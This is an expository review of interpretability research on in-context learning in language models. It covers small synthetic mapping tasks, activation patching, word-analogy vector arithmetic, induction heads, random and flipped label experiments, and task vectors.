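# Small synthetic mapping tasks as probes of in-context learning

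## How a small mapping task tests what a model does with examples

A language model does in-context learning when it uses examples in its prompt to perform a task, with no change to its weights. Researchers often study how this works using very small tasks. A typical prompt reads "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Italy →", and the correct continuation is "Rome". Each complete pair is a demonstration, and the final input, left without an output, is the query. The rule that links inputs to outputs, here country to capital, is a mapping task.

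The prompt doesn't state the rule, and none of the demonstrations mentions Rome. To answer correctly, the model must infer the rule from the demonstrations and recall a fact about Italy from pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. Because the task is so small, researchers can change either the rule or the fact, keep the other fixed, and then look for what changed inside the network.

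### From the prompt to the prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. This prompt has about ten tokens. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. LLaMA 7B, one of the models in Hendel, Geva and Globerson's *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state.

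A layer does not replace the hidden state it receives; it adds to it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the step for the last token of a prompt as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + m(ℓ) + a(ℓ,1) + … + a(ℓ,J)

Here h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ, m(ℓ) is the output of that layer's feed-forward block, and each a is the output of one of its J attention heads. An attention head moves information between positions by computing a weight for each earlier token and bringing a weighted mixture of their contents to the current one. A feed-forward block has access only to the position it is working on. Any information about France and Paris in the hidden state at the final arrow therefore arrived through attention heads. The feed-forward blocks can only transform that information or add associations from their own weights.

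After the last layer, a decoder turns the hidden state at the final arrow into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If "Rome" gets the highest probability, the model has answered correctly.

The decoder can also be applied to earlier layers, where it gives a rough view of the computation under way. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, gave GPT-2 Medium, a small model, one question and answer about the capital of France and then asked for the capital of Poland. In the first layers, neither the country nor its capital stood out. At layer 18, the top-ranked word was the input country, "Poland". The feed-forward block of layer 19 then added an update that moved "Warsaw" to the top, where it stayed. Their prompt contained the word "capital", so the model did not have to infer the rule from examples. They saw this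 pattern only for one-to-one relations.

Prompts that contain only example pairs require more of the model. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, traced how Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, processes country-to-capital prompts. Information moved from each country to the capital beside it, and from the capitals to the last separator, where information from the query also arrived. On this task, the model also needed information to pass from each example pair to the next.

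### Five families of rule

A task suite collects many such tasks in one format. Hendel and colleagues sorted the tasks in their suite into four categories. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, kept those categories and added bijection tasks.

| Category | Example | Another example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | France → Paris (country to capital) | Macron → French (person to language) |
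| Algorithmic | a → b (next letter) | a,b,c → c (last item of a list) |
| Translation | bonjour → hello (French to English) | hello → hola (English to Spanish) |
| Linguistic | go → went (present to past) | cat → cats (singular to plural) |
| Bijection | a ↔ A (switch the case) | hello ↔ bonjour (switch the language) |

Knowledge tasks depend on facts that the model stored in pretraining. Algorithmic tasks require a simple operation on characters or lists. Translation tasks need word pairs across two languages, and linguistic tasks mostly need the forms of a word, some regular and some not. A bijection task combines a one-to-one mapping with its inverse. In the prompt "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", the right answer is "d". Every input has one correct output, but the query determines the direction of the mapping. Dong and colleagues devised such tasks to test a predicted limit of task vectors,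 which are hidden states that carry a task from one prompt into another.

Papers draw the boundaries between task categories differently. Hendel and colleagues class antonyms as linguistic, although happy → sad depends on meaning rather than form. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, puts antonyms under stored word associations and English–Spanish translation under factual recall. Nadaf also expected character-level tasks to go badly in an experiment on steering models, but extracting the first letter of a word worked at least some of the time on all six models. Nadaf concluded that a task's category predicts success only as a proxy for what a model is already good at. The categories describe the rule as a person would state it, which is a weak guide to how a network computes it.

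These families appeal to experimenters because they offer control. The answers are short and undisputed. Hendel and colleagues used only single-token outputs, so one next-token prediction settles whether the model was right. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, point out that clear, verifiable answers allow a simple accuracy score. Their own tasks were much looser, such as rewriting text in a given style, so they needed a language model to score the responses from 0 to 10.

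The format also stays constant while the content varies, and a short list of pairs yields many prompts. The 197 countries and capitals that Todd and colleagues compiled yield more than seven million different prompts with two demonstrations and a query. Simple tasks can be chained into composite tasks whose parts are known exactly. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), for example, chains the gerund task with uppercasing (write → WRITING).

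Perhaps the most useful property of these tasks is that different tasks can share the same inputs. Present-to-past maps go → went, while present-to-gerund maps go → going. If the query is "walk" in both, only the demonstrations can explain why a model answers "walked" in one and "walking" in the other. Reversing a task, such as changing France → Paris to Paris → France, keeps the word pairs but changes the direction, which helps to distinguish a loose association between two words from a rule that maps one to the other.

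Pairs need to be chosen carefully because a few demonstrations usually fit more than one rule. Bakalova and colleagues deliberately used verbs such as "put", which have the same present and past form. The pair put → put therefore fits both the past-tense task and copying. The prompt about France and Japan is also ambiguous, because Paris, Tokyo and Rome are both the capitals and the largest cities of their countries. A query such as "Australia" would distinguish the capital rule from the largest-city rule.

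### Activation patching on one example

A correct answer shows that the model arrived at some usable rule, and leaves open where in the network this happened. Activation patching addresses that by replacing part of a model's internal state with the state from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a simple version in six steps. For the capital task it might go like this:

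1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect. Take "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Italy →" and "France → French, Japan → Japanese, Italy →". The inputs and the query are the same; only the rule changes, and with it the answer, from "Rome" to "Italian".
2. Choose what to replace, for instance the hidden state at the final arrow after layer 12.
3. Run the capital prompt and save that hidden state.
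4. Run the language prompt, overwrite its hidden state at the same place with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish.
5. Compare the model's scores for "Rome" and "Italian" with those from the unpatched run.
6. Repeat for other layers, positions or attention heads.

If the answer swings from "Italian" to "Rome", the replaced state was enough to change it. Usually the swing is partial, and a number is more informative than a yes or no. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, uses the share of the clean result that a patch restores:

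restored share = (Δ patched − Δ corrupted) / (Δ clean − Δ corrupted)

The patch copies a saved state from the clean run into the corrupted run. Δ measures performance on the clean prompt's answer, here as the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Italian". Suppose Δ is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after the patch. The patch closes 6 points of the 8-point gap, so the restored share is 75%.

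In this example, the hidden state at the final arrow of the capital prompt already contains "Rome" by the late layers, so patching it there would restore the answer perfectly without showing anything about the rule. Hendel and colleagues avoided this problem with a dummy query, taking the hidden state from a prompt that ended in a different input. Suppose the capital prompt ends in "Kenya" and the language prompt still ends in "Italy". If the patched model produces "Nairobi", the saved state carried an answer, but if it produces "Rome", the state carried something closer to the rule, which the later layers then applied to Italy.

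Patching finds different components depending on how the two prompts differ. If one prompt maps countries to capitals and the other maps them to languages, patching locates the components that handle the rule. If both prompts use the capital task but one has Italy where the other has Spain, it locates the components that handle the country. It does not detect components that do the same work in both runs, such as any that respond to the arrow format.

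The direction of the patch also matters. Copying a clean state into a corrupted run tests whether the clean state is sufficient for the behaviour, while copying a corrupted state into a clean run tests whether the clean state is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric. If either of two attention heads can do the job alone, corrupting one changes nothing, so a test of necessity would miss both, but restoring one recovers the answer. If the job needs both heads, corrupting either breaks the answer and restoring only one has no effect.

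*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the choice of metric and the way of corrupting the prompt can each lead to a different interpretation, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Accuracy is a risky metric for a first search because it doesn't change when a component raises the score for "Rome" without making it the top answer. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between two answers' scores, but warn that it can also rise because the patch has lowered the wrong answer's score.

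### Controls and the explanations they rule out

A model that answers "Rome" may not have used the demonstrations, because "Italy" and "Rome" occur together so often that it might produce one after the other anyway. The zero-shot baseline, accuracy on the query alone ("Italy →"), measures how often the model succeeds without demonstrations. It varies widely between tasks. In Hendel and colleagues' tests, LLaMA 30B with no demonstrations picked the first item of a list 96% of the time but never converted a lowercase letter to uppercase. High accuracy with demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that the model used them on the first task and strong evidence on the second. A good score for a vector that is supposed to carry a task may likewise only mean that the task was easy, so Tikhonov and colleagues compare the vector's results with both the zero-shot result and the result with full demonstrations.

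Demonstrations might also help without teaching any rule, by showing the format and the kind of output (here, cities). To test for this, Todd and colleagues shuffle the outputs, as in "France → Tokyo, Japan → Paris, Italy →". Shuffling keeps the words, the arrows and the kind of output, but removes the systematic link between input and output. If accuracy hardly drops, the correct pairing contributed little to it.

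Wrong answers on these tasks are informative. When Bakalova and colleagues blocked or corrupted the flow of task information in Gemma-2 2B, most of the errors they could interpret involved the model copying the query, copying another word from the prompt, or giving a word of the right type, such as another country's capital. Each of these is a sensible continuation for a model that has picked up the format of the task but not its rule.

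Shuffling is an imperfect control, though. A model can infer the task from seeing athletes paired with sports, even when every pair is wrong. In a task with few possible outputs, such as mapping locations to continents, shuffling also leaves many pairs correct by chance. Such tasks need a further check, because a model can score well by always giving the most common output. Todd and colleagues calculated the score from that strategy and selected attention heads using only tasks on which the model scored higher with ten demonstrations.

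Holding the query out of the demonstrations prevents the model from copying the answer. If "Italy → Rome" were already among the demonstrations, an attention head could find the earlier "Italy" and repeat what followed, without using the relation between countries and capitals. Todd and colleagues therefore keep the query's correct output out of the prompt. Researchers who fit or tune something on the word pairs also need to split the whole list. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) divides 739 English–French pairs into 579 for demonstrations, 32 for validation and 128 for testing, so that a good test score can't come from fitting to the test pairs.

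With copying ruled out, the model must have learned in pretraining that Rome is Italy's capital, and it very probably learned the mapping from countries to capitals there too. The demonstrations may then have only identified a mapping the model already had, which is task recognition. In task learning, the model acquires from the demonstrations a mapping it did not get from pretraining. This is a stronger claim, and no control on a list of real capitals can establish it.

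## Word analogies and the first dispute over demonstrations, 2013 to early 2023

Researchers tested neural networks on countries and capitals years before any network could take demonstrations in a prompt. The early tests were for word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that each stand for one word. A small network learns them by predicting words from the words around them. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) trained such vectors on about six billion tokens of Google News. They wanted a more demanding test than checking that the vector for "Italy" is close to the one for "France", so they tested whether the vectors also reflect relations, such as the one that links "big" to "biggest" and "small" to "smallest".

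### Paris − France + Italy

They wrote a list of word pairs for each of 14 relations and combined the pairs into 19,544 questions. Five of the relations are semantic, including capitals, currencies, and American cities with their states. The other nine are grammatical, such as past tenses, plurals and comparatives. Capitals, currencies, past tenses and plurals reappear in the suites that researchers later built for language models. Those suites also make many questions from short lists, as this one did in making about 2,500 questions from 68 cities.

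The method for answering a question treats a relation as the difference between two vectors, called the offset. For the capital of Italy it computes

x = Paris − France + Italy

and returns the word whose vector is closest to x, leaving out the three words in the question. Closeness here means cosine similarity, v·w / (|v| |w|), which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, with France at (2, 1), Paris at (2, 4) and Italy at (5, 1). The offset Paris − France is (0, 3), and adding it to Italy gives (5, 4). If Rome lies at (5, 4.2) and no other word is closer in angle, the method answers correctly.

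The best vectors in the study had 1,000 numbers each and got 65.6% of the questions right, while vectors from an earlier recurrent network got 24.6%. Only exact matches counted as correct. One model completed big → bigger, small → with "larger", a comparative but not the expected "smaller". Averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using one, raised accuracy by about 10 points.

*Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) showed that these scores came partly from related words lying close together, which weakened them as evidence that a relation is a consistent direction in the vector space. A plural usually lies very close to its singular, so the offset from "banana" to "bananas" is short. Adding it to "dog" hardly moves the point, and the nearest word apart from "dog" itself is likely to be "dogs", whatever the offset's direction.

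Linzen measured this by leaving out parts of the formula. Ignoring the example pair and returning the nearest neighbour of the query word got 70% of the plurals right. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still got 45%. When Linzen let the full method choose any word, including those in the question, it returned the query word 93% of the time. The example pair did help, since the usual method scored 60% over all 14 relations, against 24% for the nearest neighbour alone. Linzen urged later studies to report the nearest-neighbour score, which is equivalent to the zero-shot baseline for a prompt.

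Another check was to reverse the questions. The same offset is used in both directions, so a method that depends on it should do about equally well in each, but accuracy fell by 11 points on average. For well-known capitals, it was 90% from capital to country but 53% from country to capital, the direction of the France → Paris task. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) traced the weakness to the offsets, which differ too much between word pairs for the arithmetic to work.

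The test set was also narrower than its size suggests. *SubGram* (2018) found that the 10,675 grammatical questions were built from only 313 distinct pairs. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) reported in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* that 57% of the semantic questions concerned capitals. They built a more balanced replacement, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), with 40 relations of 50 pairs each. Ten relations cover inflection (student → students), ten the derivation of new words (life → lifeless), ten word meaning (sofa → couch) and ten world knowledge (Athens → Greece).

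Vectors from GloVe, then a leading method, scored 80.4% on the older set and 28.5% on BATS. The average hides large differences between relations. A second kind of vector, built from word counts, reached 79% on capitals at its best setting but never more than 2% on animals and their young (cat → kitten). Newer embeddings were also uneven. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2024), OpenAI's ada-002 reached 76% on inflection and under 12% on world knowledge with the same offset method. A high average on word pairs can therefore come from a few easy relations, and the same is true of the task suites that followed.

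Later studies applied BATS, which was meant for word vectors, to language models. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) used BATS pairs as examples in queries to BERT and Albert, two early transformers, and the largest Albert model beat the GloVe vectors by a wide margin. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) used BATS pairs in prompts for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. In *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026) extended the lists to 100 pairs per relation.

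### From vector arithmetic to prompts

In the offset method, the network supplies only the word vectors. The experimenter carries out the analogy by choosing to add and subtract them and to exclude the question words from the possible answers. Few-shot prompting left that work to the model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, and tested it by including demonstrations in the prompt, typically 10 to 100 of them.

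On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% without demonstrations ("zero-shot"), 68.0% with one and 71.2% in the few-shot setting. The zero-shot prompts contained an instruction, so they gave the model more help than the query alone would. On most tasks, the benefit of demonstrations grew with model size. Some of the tasks were small mappings on words, such as turning "alaok" back into "koala" or removing stray symbols from a word. Brown and colleagues designed several of these to be unlikely to appear in the training text.

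Brown and colleagues acknowledged that the scores did not show whether the model was learning a new task from the prompt or recognising one it had met in training. They thought both happened, depending on the task, but had no experiment that could separate the two. In their view, translation had to come from pretraining, while unscrambling words or using an invented word looked more like learning from scratch.

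### Induction heads, and why copying is not enough

In March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed a mechanism in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They argued that much of what a model gains from its context might come from attention heads that continue repeated patterns. The group, at Anthropic, had already found such heads in two-layer models and named them induction heads. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next.

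This takes two heads in different layers. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of B also records that A came before. The induction head then attends to a position whose recorded predecessor matches the current token and copies the token at that position. The rule works for any A and B, so Olsson and colleagues tested for it with repeated sequences of random tokens, where familiarity with real text doesn't help. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the same rule made a model's prediction worse at one point. "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" twice, so the model predicted "Dursley" again when the text was "Mrs Potter".

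"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured the value of context by comparing how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text and the 50th. Across models of many sizes, this gap jumped from under 0.15 to roughly 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction loss) early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models, which cannot chain two heads, formed no induction heads and showed no jump. When the architecture was changed so that a single layer could match on the preceding token, one-layer models showed the jump too. In small models without feed-forward blocks, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the benefit of context.

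Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that induction heads account for most in-context learning in models of any size, but their evidence for large models was correlational. Their measure of in-context learning also covers far more than few-shot tasks. For example, a model scores well if it predicts a character's name better on the fifth appearance than on the first.

Literal copying cannot complete "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Italy →" because the answer, "Rome", is not in the prompt. An induction head that matches on the current token, the last arrow, promotes "Paris" and "Tokyo" because they followed the earlier arrows. A head that matches on "Italy" has no earlier occurrence to copy from.

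Olsson and colleagues expected a looser version of the mechanism, in which A and B need only resemble the earlier pair. In a model of 13 billion parameters, they found heads that passed the random-token test and also did something more abstract. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, one head attended to the word in an earlier language that matched the next word due. It did not always directly raise the score of the correct translation, and they guessed that later layers complete the translation. This behavior is much closer to what the capital task needs, though they did not explain how the later layers would do their part.

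Another head handled lines such as "March snake: 0" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines with the same combination. All four labels already appear in the prompt, so once the head has found a matching line, copying its label is sufficient. The same is true of text classification, the subject of most of the dispute over demonstrations.

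### Random labels

A typical prompt in these experiments contains several film reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative", followed by an unlabeled review. Researchers kept the reviews the same and changed the labels in three ways.

| Labels | "A great film" | "A dull film" | What the model can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | negative | the labels' meaning and the pairing |
| Random | either | either | the labels' meaning |
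| Flipped | negative | positive | meaning and pairing, which conflict |
| Abstract | 1 | 0 | the pairing |

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) started the dispute. It tested six models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 classification and 10 multiple-choice datasets, though the two largest models ran on only six of the 26. It used two ways of scoring the answers for each model. Replacing the correct labels in a prompt's 16 demonstrations with random ones usually lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Leaving out the demonstrations generally lowered it much more.

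With two possible labels, random labels are correct half the time on average, so a weak signal remains. A further test removed it by making every label in the prompt wrong, on nine datasets and two models. In three of the four combinations of model and task type, the wrong labels preserved 92% to 100% of the gain over no demonstrations. In the fourth, GPT-J on classification, performance fell by nearly 10 points but was still better than with no demonstrations.

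Other changes to the prompt hurt performance more. Swapping the inputs for sentences from an unrelated collection lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly. When the prompt no longer showed inputs paired with labels, most of the benefit of demonstrations disappeared. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly inform a model about the kind of input, the possible labels and the format, and that the model brings the mapping from pretraining. They wrote that their findings suggest language models do not learn new tasks from the prompt, if learning means picking up the link between its inputs and labels.

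The paper acknowledged exceptions to these averages. On a dataset of financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by almost 14 points. The paper also cited earlier observations that models might rely more on correct labels in synthetic tasks with a limited range of inputs. A list of countries and capitals fits that description well.

### Task recognition and task learning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, suspected that the two camps were describing different abilities, and named them task recognition and task learning. They gave recognition an exact form. A model that only recognises the task satisfies

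p(y | x, pairs) = p(y | x, inputs, labels)

where x is the query and y its label. The left side depends on which input goes with which label. The right side depends only on which inputs and which labels occur, so re-pairing them makes no difference to the prediction.

Random labels test task recognition, because the pairing of inputs with labels then carries no information about the task. To test task learning, the researchers used abstract labels, replacing words such as "positive" and "negative" with numbers, letters or symbols, and left any description of the task out of the prompt. They reassigned the abstract labels for each prompt because they had noticed that pretrained models tend to associate even "0" with "negative". They ran the tests on 16 classification datasets with three model families: GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion parameters), LLaMA (7 to 65 billion) and OPT (350 million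 to 66 billion).

With random labels, accuracy barely changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. The smallest GPT-3 model was already about 10 points above chance with eight demonstrations. With abstract labels, small models gained nothing from extra demonstrations, while large ones improved steadily. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones. LLaMA 65B also improved but still scored lower than it did with correct labels. Accuracy with abstract labels rose more slowly on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another.

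This partly explained the earlier result. Min and colleagues had mostly tested models of up to 13 billion parameters with 16 demonstrations, a range in which correct and random labels give similar scores. Pan and colleagues found that the gap widened with larger models and longer prompts. They concluded in 2023 that models of all sizes recognise tasks but only large ones also learn them.

### Flipped labels

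A harder test uses demonstrations that contradict what the model already knows. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels in the demonstrations for six two-label tasks, with 16 demonstrations per label, and scored the answers against the true labels. A model that ignores the reversal keeps its usual accuracy, while one that follows it falls below 50%. A model that is normally 90% accurate would drop to 10% if it followed the reversal perfectly.

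OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it reversed most of its answers. Small models hardly changed. Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which hurt small models much more than large ones. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, Google's PaLM was near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above it at 540 billion. Wei and colleagues described both abilities, reversing answers and learning from arbitrary labels, as emerging with scale.

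Model size did not fully explain even Wei and colleagues' own results. The accuracy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fell only to about 50% with reversed labels, and they had to class it as a "small" model because of this behavior. With abstract labels, the same model had matched its normal accuracy in experiments by Pan and colleagues at Princeton. It therefore seems easier for a model to attach a new symbol to a category than to override a word's existing meaning.

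Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, had a mixed effect. It raised the smallest PaLM model's accuracy with "foo" and "bar" by 9.6 points. With reversed labels, the tuned PaLM models did not go clearly below 50%, whereas the untuned ones went as low as 31%. Wei and colleagues inferred that tuning strengthens a model's reliance on the meaning of labels more than its ability to learn from how inputs and labels are paired. But text-davinci-002 comes from OpenAI's instruction-tuned family, so the effect may depend on the kind of tuning. They avoided comparing the OpenAI families because they could not tell what else differed between them.

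Later in 2023, *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* reported that reversed labels usually made LLaMA and Falcon models significantly worse too. By then it was hard to argue that the pairing of inputs with labels made little difference, though its effect varied with the model, the number of demonstrations and whether the labels had a meaning of their own.

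### The two abilities during pretraining

All of these experiments used fully trained models. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) used Pan and colleagues' random and abstract labels to test 16 versions of each model saved during pretraining, plus the final one. They counted the two abilities as competing whenever one score rose and the other fell by more than one point each between successive versions. For some models this happened more than half the time.

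They also measured the intensity of the competition by dividing the loss in one ability by the gain in the other. Models with a higher average intensity tended to end up worse at in-context learning (correlation −0.591). In the Pythia family, whose models share training data and procedure, larger models mostly showed less competition.

"Competition" may be too strong a word. Two scores that vary independently also move in opposite directions about half the time, and the correlation comes from a few models, two of which did not follow the trend. The study does suggest that recognition and learning are separate abilities, since a model can get better at one while getting worse at the other.

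### What open-ended word mappings add

Classification dominated this literature for practical reasons. When a task has two to six possible labels, experimenters can easily draw one at random, reverse them or replace them with symbols. Pan and colleagues gave this as their reason for leaving out other tasks. Min and colleagues explained that free-form answers are difficult because the experimenter needs outputs that are wrong for their inputs but, taken together, still look like the right kind of output.

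Short word mappings easily meet that condition, since a shuffled list of capitals still contains only capitals. With ten different outputs, a random shuffle leaves only one correct pair on average. Guessing also stops being a problem, because a model guessing at random labels 50% of film reviews correctly but gets almost no capitals right.

The greater advantage is that the prompt does not contain the answer. In a classification task, a model can always succeed by finding a similar demonstration and copying its label, so a good score could come from the looser kind of induction head. To complete "Italy →", the model needs some internal state that specifies the relation, and it must apply that state to a word whose answer it has not seen. The old analogy relations became attractive again when researchers began to look for such a state inside language models. They found vectors that could be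 added or transplanted much like the offsets of 2013.

Abstract labels kept one advantage over word analogies, because pretraining text often pairs Italy with Rome but never pairs a film review with an arbitrary symbol chosen for that prompt. Even so, a model that labels a good review "1" has only learned a new name for a distinction it could already draw, and Pan and colleagues conceded that this might count as an advanced form of recognition. A stricter test of task learning needs a mapping whose individual pairs are also new, such as a cipher made up for the experiment.

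## Task vectors and the eighteen-task suite, 2023

In May 2023, Merullo and colleagues reported a vector in GPT-2 Medium that mapped countries to their capitals. They found it by following the model's top-ranked word from layer to layer. They tested six models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to the open multilingual model BLOOM (176 billion), with one demonstration in each prompt.

Merullo and colleagues concentrated on three tasks. The world capitals task covered 248 countries and territories. The past tense task used 1,567 verbs in prompts such as "Today I abandon. Yesterday I abandoned. Today I abolish. Yesterday I". The coloured objects task came from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests. Each prompt contains a list of objects, such as "a brown sheet of paper", and a question about the colour of one of them. Merullo and colleagues cared only about the form of the answer,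 which in effect made this an uppercasing task. The answer in the demonstration was "Silver", with a capital letter, so the model had to find "brown" in the text and turn it into "Brown".

### From Poland to Warsaw by addition

Decoding the hidden states early showed a similar sequence in most of the models. First the input word (Poland, brown, abolish) rose towards the top of the ranking. About two-thirds of the way through the network, the answer abruptly replaced it and then stayed on top. Merullo and colleagues called the first two stages argument formation and function application. The pattern was clearer in larger models and disappeared when the prompt already contained the answer. When an earlier sentence gave Warsaw as the capital of Poland, GPT-2 Medium's top word changed from a meaningless fragment to "Warsaw" at layer 16, without a "Poland" stage.

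In the original Poland prompt, the switch came from m(19), the output of the feed-forward block in layer 19. Adding m(19) to a state that decodes to "China" should give "Beijing" if m(19) carries something like "capital of", but not if it carries only "Warsaw".

To test this, Merullo and colleagues saved the vector from one prompt and ran the model on nonsense such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The natural continuation is "China", and nothing in the text hints at capitals. They replaced the outputs of the last six feed-forward blocks with the saved vector. On average, the correct capital rose from about tenth place to third. It reached the top in 21.3% of cases, compared with 53.5% for the uppercasing vector and 7.8% for the past-tense vector. Irregular verbs rose about as much as regular ones, so the past-tense vector did more than promote "-ed". Subtracting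 the uppercasing vector produced lowercase words.

These vectors are offsets like those of 2013, except that the network computed them itself. They worked only part of the time. For capitals, the vector had no real effect in about 37% of cases, which Merullo and colleagues attributed to the model's limited information about less-mentioned countries. Sometimes it produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. In GPT-J, the same procedure worked well for uppercasing but only weakly for the other two tasks.

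Word arithmetic on hidden states may fail partly because a hidden state holds much besides a word's meaning. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) tested sums such as Athens − Greece + China on hidden states from Llama-2-7b. The nearest neighbour was the right word 47% of the time. First passing the states through the weights of attention heads that copy word meanings raised accuracy to 80%. The candidate answers were limited to words from the same task, which made this test easier than the 2013 one, where the candidates were a whole vocabulary.

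### Where the pattern appeared

Merullo and colleagues found evidence that this happens only with one-to-one relations when they tried six more tasks. Three were not one-to-one: animal to kind of animal, person to nationality, and country to official language. On these three, the input word hardly rose in the middle layers. Difficulty does not explain the difference, because GPT-2 Medium got 73% of the nationalities and 71% of the languages right. It got only 12% right when adding "un-" to adjectives and 22% on third-person verbs, both one-to-one tasks where the pattern did appear.

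Noun plurals are one-to-one too, but the model showed the pattern on them only some of the time. The comparison is also confounded, because all the one-to-one tasks except capitals change the form of a word, while the other three require a fact or a category. Six extra tasks are too few to tell which difference matters.

In another experiment, Merullo and colleagues removed feed-forward blocks, starting from the top of the network. Removing 24 of them from BLOOM reduced accuracy on coloured objects by 17% when the model could copy "brown" unchanged, and by 73% when it had to produce "Brown". They concluded that feed-forward blocks recall associations from pretraining while attention heads copy from the prompt.

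The two stages partly overlap. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, found the same stages in GPT-2 Small without any demonstrations, using prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of X is". Two attention heads carried the country to the last position. When they decoded what one of these heads extracts from a country's hidden state, the correct capital was among the top five words, so some of the lookup happens before the feed-forward block that seems to perform it.

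Early decoding can also mislead, because a readable word may play no part in the computation. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, gave Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". "Texas" was readable at "Dallas" and at the last token, just before "Austin" replaced it there. Swapping "Texas" for "California" at "Dallas" changed the answer to "Sacramento". But across their questions of this kind, the model did not use the state or country that was readable at the last token. The word "Poland" in the middle layers of GPT-2 could likewise be a by-product. The nonsense prompts show that the saved vector promotes capitals, but not whether it acts on the country at the last position, since later attention heads could still fetch "China" from the prompt.

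### Eighteen tasks and their word lists

Five months later, Hendel and colleagues asked the broader question of whether a model's whole use of its demonstrations can pass through one vector. They tested seven models on 18 tasks, using prompts that contained only pairs and arrows and did not name the relation. In the same month, Todd and colleagues released their work on function vectors, which are built from attention-head outputs.

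| Category | Tasks | Source of the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | first item of a list, last item, next letter, previous letter, to lowercase, to uppercase | a program |
| Translation | French to English, Spanish to English, English to French, English to Spanish | lists of frequent words, translated with the software package NLTK |
| Linguistic | present to gerund, present to past, singular to plural, antonyms | public lists of verb forms, irregular plurals and antonyms |
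| Knowledge | country to capital, person to language, location to continent, location or person to religion | a 2022 dataset for research on editing facts in GPT models |

The data sources affect what a score means. The plurals come from a list of irregular plurals, so the example "cat → cats" makes the task look easier than it probably was. Frequent words often have several good translations, and a model gets no credit for one that isn't on the list. The letter tasks have at most 26 different queries each.

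The paper's description of the tasks also contains errors, such as giving "hola → hello", which is Spanish to English, as the example for English to Spanish. The public word lists and code are more reliable. Later projects reused them, including *Extracting SAE task features for ICL*, which breaks task vectors down into simpler components.

Restricting the suite to single-token answers avoids a problem that Merullo and colleagues had encountered. GPT-2 splits "Purple" into "Pur" and "ple", and their uppercasing vector promoted such split words much less than whole ones. But the restriction is likely to leave mostly famous capital cities in the suite, because rare names tend to need several tokens.

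### One vector between the demonstrations and the query

Hendel and colleagues wrote their hypothesis as

T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

T is the model, S the set of demonstrations and x the query. On the left, the model receives the demonstrations and the query together. On the right, A first compresses the demonstrations into a vector θ = A(S) without using the query, and f then applies θ to the query without using the demonstrations. This separation comes from learning theory, where a learning algorithm uses training data to choose a function's parameters, and the function is then applied to new inputs without the training data.

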